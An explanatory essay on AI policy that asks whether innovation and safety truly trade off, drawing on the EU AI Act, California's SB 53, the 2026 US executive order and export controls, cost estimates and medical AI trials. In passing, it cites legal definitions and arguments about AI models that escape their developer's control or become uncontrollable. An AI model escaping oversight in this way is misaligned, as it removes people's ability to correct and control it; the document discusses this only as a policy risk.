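# AI innovation and AI safety: the policy trade-off and the use of stakeholder consultation to settle it

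## What is being balanced, and who decides

AI policy is the set of laws, official guidance and voluntary agreements that governments use to try to influence how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. Most governments want the technology's economic, medical and scientific benefits, and also want to prevent the harm it can do. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes a government with "competing objectives", growth and better public services on the one hand and less risk on the other. European lawmakers intended the EU's AI Act both to protect safety and fundamental rights and to support innovation, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). Officials commonly call this a balance, which presupposes a trade-off curve, a set of best available combinations along which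 more innovation means less safety. They also commonly promise to find the right point on the curve by consulting the people and companies concerned.

### Innovation in four senses

Innovation here means the creation and spread of new AI systems and uses. It covers at least four activities: researchers find better methods or train more capable models; entrepreneurs found firms; investors fund laboratories, chips and data centres; and hospitals, banks, schools and households adopt systems that others have built. Political speech usually treats these as one thing, although the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, lists investment, innovation and adoption separately among the administration's achievements in its opening.

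Innovation can gain in one of the four senses and suffer in another. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, an AI company founded in London in 2010. Britain kept a leading research laboratory but lost an independent firm, so whether British innovation gained or suffered depends on which sense is meant.

The same holds for the effects of a safety rule, which is a legal or agreed duty meant to reduce harm from AI, such as testing, disclosure, incident reporting or a limit on release. If a government requires checks on software that sorts job applications, employers may adopt it more slowly and a start-up that sells it may struggle, but researchers training a larger language model will notice nothing. A size threshold can also limit which firms a rule affects. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, places its heavier duties only on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million,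 according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This threshold spares almost every new firm.

A pre-release review can slow research as well as adoption, though the effect on research is less obvious. Under the June executive order, developers can let the US government examine an advanced model for up to 30 days before its release, which would probably postpone adoption by a month at most. Axios (2026), in *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, reported that the developer's employees would have only limited access to the model during those weeks. If the firm's researchers had planned to use the new model in their own work, the review would slow them too. A claim that a rule "harms innovation" is therefore hard to test until the speaker says which kind of innovation they mean.

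### Ordinary harm and catastrophic risk

Most of the harm that AI does today falls on one person or one firm at a time. The EU classes some everyday uses as "high-risk", among them, as Euronews (2025) listed, the analysis of CVs, the marking of school exams and the assessment of loan applications. Imagine a CV-sorting program that has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down people with gaps in their employment. It will turn away qualified applicants, many of them parents who stayed at home with small children. The applicants never see their scores, and the employer, who sees only the shortlist, has little reason to suspect anything. (The EU's label can mislead a newcomer. "High-risk" in the AI Act mostly concerns harm of this scale, serious for the person and invisible to everyone else.)

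Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large and possibly irreversible harm, up to human extinction. A standard example is a model that gives a small group expert help in making and releasing a biological weapon. California's legislature needed a definition that courts could apply, so it set the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. This definition covers both an accident with 51 victims and human extinction, so people who agree that catastrophic risk deserves attention may have very different events in mind when they say how much delay it would justify.

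The worry about catastrophe mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, translate, and answer questions about chemistry, whereas a CV-sorting program does a single job. The Center for American Progress notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the term is a moving benchmark, since this year's frontier model will be ordinary in a few years. This is awkward for lawmakers, because a firm has to know whether a duty applies to it. California uses a fixed number, defining a frontier model as one whose training, including later adjustments, took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Anyone with the training records can check this, but it measures computing rather than ability, so a developer that learns to train an equally capable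 model with less computing can drop below the line. The federal government will instead designate models by their performance on tests of hacking ability, which tracks the danger more closely, but it will keep the tests classified.

### When a rule can act

A rule can take effect before release, at release or after harm has occurred, and the timing largely determines who bears its cost.

The strictest rule before release is an approval requirement. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, floated the idea of vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to the law and policy site Just Security. The FDA is the US agency that must approve a medicine before anyone may sell it. The EU has a related rule for high-risk systems, borrowed from its product safety law, which requires the supplier to show that a system meets a set of requirements before putting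 it on the market. Such checks can stop harm altogether, but they also delay harmless products along with dangerous ones, and their effectiveness depends on how well the examiner can predict a product's behaviour in the world.

That last condition is harder to meet for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the developer Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. The first attempt lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it also gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Nobody was hurt, but a regulator who had certified the system based on the second trial would have been wrong about how it would perform in the third.

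Rules that apply at release usually require disclosure. A frontier developer in California must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases the model, and a large frontier developer must include a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. Neither needs permission to release the model. Disclosure takes less time than approval, but it protects people only if somebody reads the report and acts on it.

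After release, a government can require developers to report accidents, or it can withdraw a model. The US Commerce Department withdrew two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, from public access from 12 June until 1 July 2026 by applying export controls to them. Under liability, an older method, nobody checks a system in advance, but a person it harms can sue, and a court may order the developer or the business that used the system to pay. This gives firms a reason to take care and leaves them free to decide how. Liability works poorly for small harms and for very large ones. Someone whose job application an AI system rejects may never learn that they have a claim, and no firm can fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns.

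Governments also have to decide whether to regulate how AI is made or only how it is used. For years British ministers preferred to regulate only its use, leaving existing regulators to deal with AI in their own sectors. Ritchie and colleagues describe how the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 strengthened fears that this was not enough. A regulator that tells banks how to assess loans, for example, is not in a position to judge whether a laboratory should release a model that can help someone build a weapon.

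### Who stands to gain or lose

Frontier developers have the most obvious stake. The Center for American Progress, a progressive US think tank, counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also in the field and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese contenders. Complying with a rule takes money and staff time, causes delay, and perhaps exposes trade secrets. Even a month's delay matters a good deal when a rival may release a better model in that time. But developers do not lose from every rule. The leading ones were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily when California made publication compulsory, so the law required little new of them and also bound competitors who might have preferred not to publish.

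The same compliance cost is a heavier burden for a firm of twenty people than for one of several thousand, so legislators often exempt smaller firms. But firms that are exempt from a duty can also be left out of the discussion. In August 2026 White House staff briefed invited companies on the new federal testing framework, and Axios reported that companies without an invitation did not know what it contained. Open models, which anyone can download and run, fall outside the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favours the large firms that have read the rules, and noted that open-source developers had largely missed the briefing. The worry is reasonable even for a firm with no current duties, since a small company that hopes to grow must guess which rules will later apply to it.

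Businesses that use AI have an interest in both innovation and safety. They gain from cheaper and better tools and lose when a rule delays one. They also lose when a tool fails, or when a government withdraws it after they have built their work around it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the June export controls because they came after release and so disrupted customers everywhere. Businesses that use AI may well prefer a slow rule they can plan for to a quick, unpredictable one.

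The people exposed to harm are the largest group, the least organised and the hardest to hear. They include job applicants, borrowers and, in a catastrophe, everyone. They would also benefit from a new medicine or a better school, so both careless releases and unnecessary delays harm them. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a package that banned AI tools for making fake nude images of real people without consent and postponed the duties on high-risk systems, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban followed a scandal over the chatbot Grok, and the victims of the images had a visible grievance. Most people rejected by a CV-sorting program do not know that they have a grievance, which may well have made the postponement easier.

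Governments also have their own interests in AI policy. They want growth, votes and military strength, and they buy AI themselves. President Trump withdrew an earlier version of the executive order in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it might slow American firms in their competition with China. The order he later signed gives federal agencies a role in choosing which "trusted partners" receive a new model early. The Center for American Progress warned that a president could abuse this discretion to favour a political ally or a company in which the president's family had invested. The warning is hypothetical and comes from an opponent of the administration, but it applies to any government that controls releases without public criteria.

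### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It prohibits some uses of AI, requires checks on high-risk systems, and places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models, who can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet them. The high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's broadly similar RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. For frontier models, the federal government relies on the voluntary testing framework of the June order, which expressly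 rules out a licensing requirement. The White House completed the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, argued that it amounted to licensing in practice. Whether Washington will override the state laws is unsettled. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on a bipartisan House proposal to do so temporarily. At the end of November, the privacy group EPIC was still disputing federal power to erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

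### Stakeholders, consultation and deliberation

A stakeholder is a person or group that a decision affects or that has a declared interest in it. The people affected don't always declare an interest. For example, an applicant rejected by AI software may not take part in a consultation to which a trade association sends a lawyer. Official lists of stakeholders tend to name groups that declare an interest. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model each year, it must take account of stakeholders "including academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities". The word "including" allows for others, but the list does not name the general public.

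In a consultation, a body gathers views in an organised way before making a decision that it keeps the power to make. This differs from a referendum, in which voters decide, and from a briefing, in which officials explain what they have already decided. In practice, these can be hard to tell apart. The June order directed federal agencies to design the testing framework "with AI developers", which sounds like consultation or something stronger. But if the text was already fixed when the companies came to the White House in August, that meeting was a briefing.

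Deliberation is discussion in which participants receive information, exchange reasons and may change their minds. Consultation does not require it: ten thousand people can each write to a ministry without reading one another's letters. Governments have used, or could use, five kinds of consultation on AI:

- In an open call for comment, an official body publishes a proposal or a set of questions, and anyone may reply in writing.
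- An expert panel is a small group of specialists whom a government asks to study the problem and recommend principles, as California did before it passed SB 53.
- In joint drafting, regulated firms and other outsiders help to write the detailed means of meeting duties that a law has already set, an arrangement known as co-regulation, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the main example.
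- In a negotiation among interest groups, organised parties such as employers, software companies and consumer advocates bargain over a text that the legislature may then adopt or ignore.
- Deliberation by randomly chosen citizens brings together a mini-public, a group drawn by lot to resemble the population, whose members hear evidence, argue about it and report their conclusions to the body that will decide.

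## The claim that innovation and safety must be traded

Governments seldom argue that innovation and safety conflict. They usually take the conflict for granted and announce which way they lean.

The British government's white paper *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* (March 2023) set out five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, for existing regulators to apply. Ministers declined at first to put the principles into law because they feared that rigid requirements would hold back innovation. But they also argued that people are slow to adopt technology they do not trust. If so, some regulation helps innovation. Both beliefs can be true, in which case safety and adoption rise together up to some point and conflict only beyond it. The ministers offered no way to tell where that point lies.

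The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The first item under its first heading is removing red tape. In the introduction, three White House advisers wrote that the AI race "is America's to win". They assumed that rules slow development, that the fastest country will lead, and that leading keeps the country secure, which would mean that a safety rule can make Americans less safe.

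India's technology ministry published guidelines in November 2025 with seven principles, one of them headed "Innovation over Restraint". This principle gives responsible innovation priority over caution, "all else being equal". The ministry assumed that existing laws already cover most harms, and that a developing country loses a great deal if useful systems arrive late. Because of the qualifier, officials can use the principle to break a tie when the arguments for and against a rule are equally strong, but not to decide how much restraint a given danger would justify.

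### The trade-off curve and three invented rules

Every set of rules a country could adopt can be plotted as a point on a graph, with innovation along the bottom and safety up the side. Some sets are poor choices because another available set would give more of both. The remaining points form the trade-off curve. A government below the curve can increase both innovation and safety, and has to give up some innovation for more safety only once it reaches the curve.

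Suppose developers in a country release 100 useful AI products a year, and AI systems cause 100 serious incidents a year. The government is considering three rules. The paperwork rule would require every developer to file a 300-page description of its product and wait six months, during which the ministry only stores the description. The reporting rule would require developers to tell one another about serious failures within days, so that others can fix the same fault. The testing rule would require an outside laboratory to examine, before release, any product that makes medical or financial decisions.

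| Invented rule | Products lost per year | Incidents prevented per year | Products lost for each incident prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Reporting | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Outside testing | 10 | 15 | 0.67 |

The last column shows how many products are lost for each incident prevented under each rule. All three rules involve a trade-off, since each loses some products and prevents some incidents. But anyone who would give up between a twentieth of a product and 20 products to prevent one incident will want the reporting rule and reject the paperwork rule. This 400-fold range probably includes nearly everyone who takes part in arguments about AI policy. Within it, people's values divide them only over outside testing, which someone who would give up a whole product to prevent an incident will support and someone who would give up only half a product will oppose. "Balance"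 is therefore a fair description of the decision about outside testing, but it is misleading for the reporting and paperwork rules.

A country can also have some innovation and some safety without having balanced one against the other. With only the paperwork rule, the imaginary country has 80 products and 99 incidents a year. If it replaces that rule with the reporting rule, it has 99 products and 80 incidents, which is better on both counts, so a minister would be wrong to defend the paperwork rule as a compromise.

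In practice, officials have to estimate what a rule will do. Two officials with identical values may disagree about outside testing because one expects it to prevent 15 incidents and the other expects two. Their disagreement is factual, so weighing innovation against safety more carefully will not settle it.

### A false choice, or a cheap one

Several scholars reject the trade-off altogether. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, argued in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe's strict digital laws do not explain why its technology industry trails America's. Bradford blamed a fragmented market, scarce capital for risky ventures, harsh bankruptcy laws and Europe's weaker record in attracting foreign talent. If this is right, repealing the laws would do little for European innovation. But it is an argument that the price of these rules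 is low, which is different from showing that there is no price. (Some go further and hold that a well-designed rule can repay its own cost, an idea associated with the economist Michael Porter.)

Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy* also calls the dichotomy misleading. It objects both to sweeping regulation based on broad values and to having no regulation, and recommends low-cost procedural safeguards built on existing law. In the example, Herbosch would look for more reporting rules and repeal the paperwork.

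*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the fullest version of this position. It argues that making AI safer does not necessarily mean slowing it down, because some measures reduce risk with almost no effect on innovation. The argument rests on four assumptions: AI as important as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within ten years; nobody knows what it will be able to do; a technology with such military value will need some government oversight; and governments need years to build the ability to oversee it. The paper concludes that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary.

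Most of the preparation consists of gathering information and hiring people who understand it. Developers would report test results and security measures to a government office, and publish whatever does not expose trade secrets. Employees could warn the government of serious dangers without losing their jobs. Public bodies would test models themselves, recruit more specialists and set voluntary standards to help firms protect their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. That leaves out the work of producing what goes into the email, but the leading developers already run such tests. Taxpayers would pay for most of the programme. Winter and Bullock are willing to spend an "almost unlimited" amount on it, because they think even a 5%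 chance of helping would justify the money. A finance ministry could fairly reply that the same reasoning would justify spending nearly any amount on nearly anything with a 5% chance of helping.

Winter and Bullock concede that their measures have other drawbacks. Badly designed reporting duties could become a burden, and broad protection for whistleblowers could help employees take trade secrets. Officials with new powers may look for occasions to use them. To address these risks, Winter and Bullock rely on careful drafting and oversight by elected politicians. They leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them.

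These measures have a more basic limit, since acting on a report may be expensive. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may one day not be enough. Their programme is valuable because it postpones the trade-off between innovation and safety and leaves a government better prepared to make it, but it does not show that a government will never have to.

### What remains of the trade-off

The best defence of the trade-off view is that governments eventually run out of measures that improve safety without reducing innovation. Once a government has adopted every rule like the reporting rule and repealed every rule like the paperwork rule, it has reached the curve, and any further gain in safety means some loss of innovation. If it could still improve safety without that loss, it would have another rule like the reporting rule left to adopt.

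This is close to being true by definition, but it matters in practice because the measures that barely slow innovation may not prevent the worst dangers. A published safety report will not stop a criminal from using a newly released model to break into a hospital's computers. Withholding the model from the public for two months might stop the attack if the hospital repairs its software in time, but every harmless customer must also wait. In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier (2026) calls the choice between speed and safety a false one, yet argues that the public does not need immediate access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Delaying access may well be good policy, but it gives up some speed for safety, which is the trade Frazier says does not exist. Proposals to slow frontier development deliberately make the same trade.

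However, this defence supports a weaker claim than politicians usually want to make. It applies only to a government that has already taken the measures that improve safety with little delay to innovation, and few governments can claim to have done that. The trade-off can also change. If researchers find a way to test in a week what now takes two months, the same protection will require much less delay.

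Another objection is that adding up products and incidents hides who benefits and who is harmed. In the imaginary country, the ten products lost to outside testing might have saved time for millions of office workers, while the 15 incidents might all have happened to people on welfare. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) discusses SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that mainly affected poor communities. In 2020 a court ruled that it violated human rights, partly because it was so opaque. A favourable total would not have answered the complaint of the people SyRI singled out, which was that the state had chosen them to carry the risk.

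This framing can change a verdict because it considers who benefits and who is harmed, which the curve leaves out. A rule that fails when judged by totals may still be right if it protects people who receive none of the benefit. But Eguiluz and colleagues go too far when they use "innovation" to mean responsible innovation, so that a harmful system does not count as innovation. The conflict remains under this definition, since a safety check will still delay some systems that would have harmed nobody.

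### Three goals instead of two

Sebastian Mallaby, a writer on economics and technology, thinks the trade-off involves more than two goals. In *Foreign Affairs*, he described an "AI trilemma" among economic, national and societal security. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The AI Trilemma*, he said that American policymakers want to keep innovation alive, stay ahead of China and calm an anxious public, and that these goals conflict.

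A ban on open AI models might reduce misuse and reassure the public, but it would also hurt the many businesses that build on them, and its effect on the competition with China is unclear. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group sceptical of both the safety camp and the race camp, more than 100 companies signed it, and Huang argued that openness is vital to American leadership. Someone who fears that Chinese firms will copy whatever Americans publish could conclude the opposite. A graph of innovation against safety cannot show this disagreement, because both sides claim to be protecting the nation.

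So the third goal does add something. But the word "trilemma" implies that a government can achieve at most two of the three. Mallaby's own summary is only that the goals conflict "in certain respects", which is easier to accept. The reporting rule in the example would barely hinder any of the three goals.

### A race that forbids restraint

The most influential argument in Washington against AI safety rules is that they would slow the United States in its race with China. It implies that almost no such rules are acceptable. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions behind it: that a country that gets ahead will stay ahead, that safety rules slow it down substantially, and that arriving first makes it more secure.

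Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) explains why leads are short. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese firm DeepSeek had a comparable model. Rivals can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Anthropic traced more than 16 million such exchanges with its models to three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The leader's progress therefore partly speeds up its rivals, and there is no point after which they have permanently lost.

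Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. Computing power may be another lasting lead. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's computing capacity for AI and Chinese companies about 10%, according to Kahl in *Foreign Affairs*. This is good evidence against the claim that every American advantage disappears in months, but weak evidence against safety rules, because requiring companies to test a model before release doesn't reduce their computing capacity.

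AI that speeds up AI research is a harder case for the critics, because if each model helps to build the next, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and electricity shortages to prevent this. They may be right, but Winter and Bullock report that current models already write most of the code for their successors at some leading laboratories, so it would be rash to base policy on that expectation. Arbel and Tokson argue more convincingly that a country wins nothing by deploying a system far more capable than people if it cannot yet control that system.

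Abiri also disputes the belief that rules greatly slow innovation, arguing that clear rules often help firms by reducing uncertainty. The race argument depends, too, on how long the delay is. A lead of several months can survive a 30-day review, particularly if the developer keeps working on its next model in the meantime, but not a pause of several years that China did not join. People who cite the race as a reason to oppose any safety rule ignore this difference.

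The third assumption concerns security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Hegseth is comparing two dangers, without counting innovation as a good in itself. He may be right about some military systems, but the claim is doubtful as a general rule because some of the dangers a hurried developer creates threaten its own country. Abiri lists cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Arbel and Tokson add that racing can create the rivalry it was meant to answer, because each government sees the other's spending as a threat and spends more.

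### The American turn of mid-2026

Between May and July 2026, the Trump administration moved from opposing most safety rules to deciding who could use particular models, but its officials talked about innovation and safety in much the same way throughout.

The change began with Mythos, the Anthropic model whose ability to find software flaws became public in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of the large Wall Street banks to warn them about the model. Frazier recounts that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that an attacker with little skill could use Mythos or a recent OpenAI model to carry out extensive cyberattacks. By early May the White House was considering government review of models before their release.

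On 19 May Vice President JD Vance told reporters that the administration was "trying to balance that safety against innovation". Two days later President Trump shelved the May draft of the order to protect the American "lead", as Binkley and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*. The version Trump signed on 2 June was almost identical to a leaked text of that draft, according to a commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, except that the voluntary review was cut from 90 days to 30. That cut was a real trade-off, since it let developers release their models sooner but gave government testers less time to find faults.

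*Executive Order 14409* (2026) contains both attitudes. Its first section credits American success to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Its third section has the National Security Agency decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The export controls on Anthropic's two models came ten days after the signing. The Commerce Department's letter barred only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to get around the models' safeguards. The company considered these flaws minor and common to other models.

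The intervention left customers without access for more than two weeks. Because the government did not publish the order or its reasons, nobody outside the government can say whether the withdrawal prevented a serious attack or resembled the paperwork rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the department probably relied on a 2018 law that lets it tell a company privately that an export needs a licence. The department had used this power fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. The intervention fits Winter and Bullock's warning, published in April, that an unprepared government may regulate suddenly and badly.

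The next intervention came before a release. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, using the administration's own argument about the AI race to criticise its policy. Even Dean Ball, who had helped to draft the Action Plan, considered the arrangement licensing in practice in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). According to the Center for American Progress, news broke on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for general release. By mid-July the administration was also choosing which companies could have early access to new models, according to two people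 cited in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that it does not approve private companies' releases.

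## How safety rules could slow useful AI

A safety rule deprives the public of useful innovation only if it stops or delays a product that would have done some good. That may not happen, because the firm may absorb the cost, a competitor may offer the same product, or the product may turn out not to work. Critics say that rules slow useful AI in at least six ways. A rule can take money and staff away from development, delay a release, impose fixed costs that small firms cannot afford, lead investors to wait, conflict with a neighbouring state's rules, or drive products and companies abroad. Each effect depends on different facts, so a rule may cause some of these problems but not others.

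### The price of compliance

While preparing the AI Act, the European Commission asked the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies what its planned duties for high-risk systems would cost. Their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) bases its estimate on an AI system worth €170,000. The system's developer would have to check training data, keep records, inform users, arrange human oversight, and test for accuracy and robustness. The researchers estimated that this would take 343 hours of work a year at €32 an hour, plus €18,300 for extra staff, data and security testing. The total of €29,277 is about 17% of the system's value.

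That is a substantial burden, but a firm will withdraw a product because of it only if the firm is not already doing most of the required work and expects too little profit to pay for the rest. A supplier that expects to earn €300,000 from a €170,000 system will pay for the work and keep selling the system. Firms will drop the products that were barely worth building for them, though these may have been very valuable to other people.

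*Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, gives most weight to these missing products. Levine argues that in the short run a rule costs officials money to administer and reduces firms' output, and that in the long run it prevents inventions. The logic is sound, but nobody can count products that never existed, so a legislator cannot use the argument to work out whether a particular rule prevented ten useful systems or none.

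A product abandoned because of safety rules can occasionally be identified. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, described a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety light barriers. The firm developed an AI camera to tell people from animals, but abandoned the project after looking at the documentation, testing and monitoring that the AI Act would require. The factory presumably went on losing output. But a camera that mistook a worker for an animal could leave a dangerous machine running, so at least some of that testing would have been worth doing.

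### Where the €31 billion came from

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the pro-industry Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), published a much larger estimate. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) wrote that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. The CEPS researchers used two forecasts of European AI investment, and the higher one adds up to about €182 billion for 2021 to 2025. Seventeen per cent of that is €31 billion. But the researchers did not stop there. They went on to deduct work that firms already do, and then to count only high-risk systems, which they assumed to be 10% of the total. Adding up their yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 gives these results:

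| Systems counted | Higher market forecast | Lower market forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems, no deduction for existing practice | €31.3 billion | €13.6 billion |
| All AI systems, existing practice deducted | €24.2 billion | €10.4 billion |
| High-risk systems only, existing practice deducted | €2.4 billion | €1.0 billion |

The think tank CEPS replied that September in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It pointed out that the main duties applied only to high-risk systems, and that even then the full 17% applied only to a firm that previously met none of the requirements. CEPS also objected to Mueller's claim that sectors making up about 35% of the economy were high-risk, because the draft law covered particular uses within a sector, such as software that assesses students, rather than all of education.

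Mueller's defence, quoted in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), was that the debate depended on the share of systems that would count as high-risk. That share was uncertain. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, challenged the 10% assumption in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022) because the definition was so broad. But this uncertainty does not justify the €31 billion figure. If 35% of systems were high-risk, the higher forecast would give about €8.5 billion. To reach €31 billion, every AI system in Europe, including spam filters, would have to be high-risk, and every developer would have to start from nothing.

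The claim about investment is even weaker. Mueller appears to have rounded up the same 17%, but a 17% extra cost reduces investment by that much only if firms take all of it out of a fixed development budget rather than passing some of it on to customers.

Costs could also exceed the CEPS total, which leaves out certification by an outside body. The same researchers priced that at €16,800 to €23,000 per system, and most of the experts they consulted thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gave a lower total, between €100 million and €500 million by 2025. The high-risk duties had not begun by the end of 2025, so the law had not imposed the forecast costs by then. Bonefeld-Dahl's March 2026 article nevertheless used the €31 billion figure in its headline. It gave DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate as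 €3.3 billion a year.

### Fixed costs and small firms

A total also does not show which firms pay, an objection that the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* raises against the CEPS study. The quality management system, a set of internal procedures for designing, testing and correcting products, is probably the largest fixed cost under the AI Act and so the heaviest for small firms. CEPS estimated that a new system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. At the upper end, a firm with annual sales of €2 million would spend 20% of its sales on the system in the first year, while a firm with sales of €200 million would spend 0.2%.

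Commission staff answered that most companies making AI systems already have such procedures. This is plausible for an established maker of medical devices but much less so for a start-up with its first product. At a workshop held by the CEPS researchers, some participants suggested platforms where small firms could share the cost, and others pointed to Singapore, which subsidises small firms' testing.

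The Commission declined to exempt small suppliers of high-risk systems, reasoning that a small software firm can affect millions of people. That is a good reason, because the harm depends on the number of users, not employees. But without subsidies, refusing the exemption gives large firms an advantage. Levine warns that large firms may seek this advantage deliberately by lobbying for audits that their rivals cannot afford. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interests. However, the advantage slows innovation as a whole only if the small firms were building something that the large ones would not have built.

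### What a year's delay costs

Delaying a product that saves lives can do serious harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

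Suppose a rule keeps this system out of use for a year, and 700 of every 100,000 women screened that year have a cancer that doctors will find either at the screening or before the next one. Ordinary reading detects about 517 of these cancers at screening and AI-supported reading about 564, so the delay leaves about 47 more undetected at screening per 100,000 women. The figure would be 34 if 500 of the women had such a cancer, and 67 if 1,000 did.

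This estimate assumes that every clinic would have adopted the system on the first day and that it works as well elsewhere as it did in Sweden. Both assumptions are optimistic. The estimate also holds the number of cancers fixed, although AI may find slow-growing tumours that would otherwise have stayed hidden for years, some of which never need treatment. The 47 undetected cancers are delayed diagnoses and should not be counted as deaths. Some of the women will notice a lump within months, and others will be diagnosed at the next screening. In the trial, cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance.

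A safety check can take less than a year. The CEPS researchers found that comparable certificates for computer security took about three months in France and up to two in the Netherlands. A three-month delay would leave about 12 cancers undetected where 100,000 women attend screening each year. This calculation itself depends on a check. The trial's researchers gave about half of the women the ordinary reading, and without that comparison nobody would know that the AI was better.

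If a program is checked only after hospitals adopt it, they may already be relying on one that works poorly. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, that was supposed to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The program missed two thirds of those who developed sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Doctors can recognise sepsis without a program, so the patients it missed did not necessarily go untreated. The researchers used existing records, so a similar check before purchase need not have delayed anyone's treatment.

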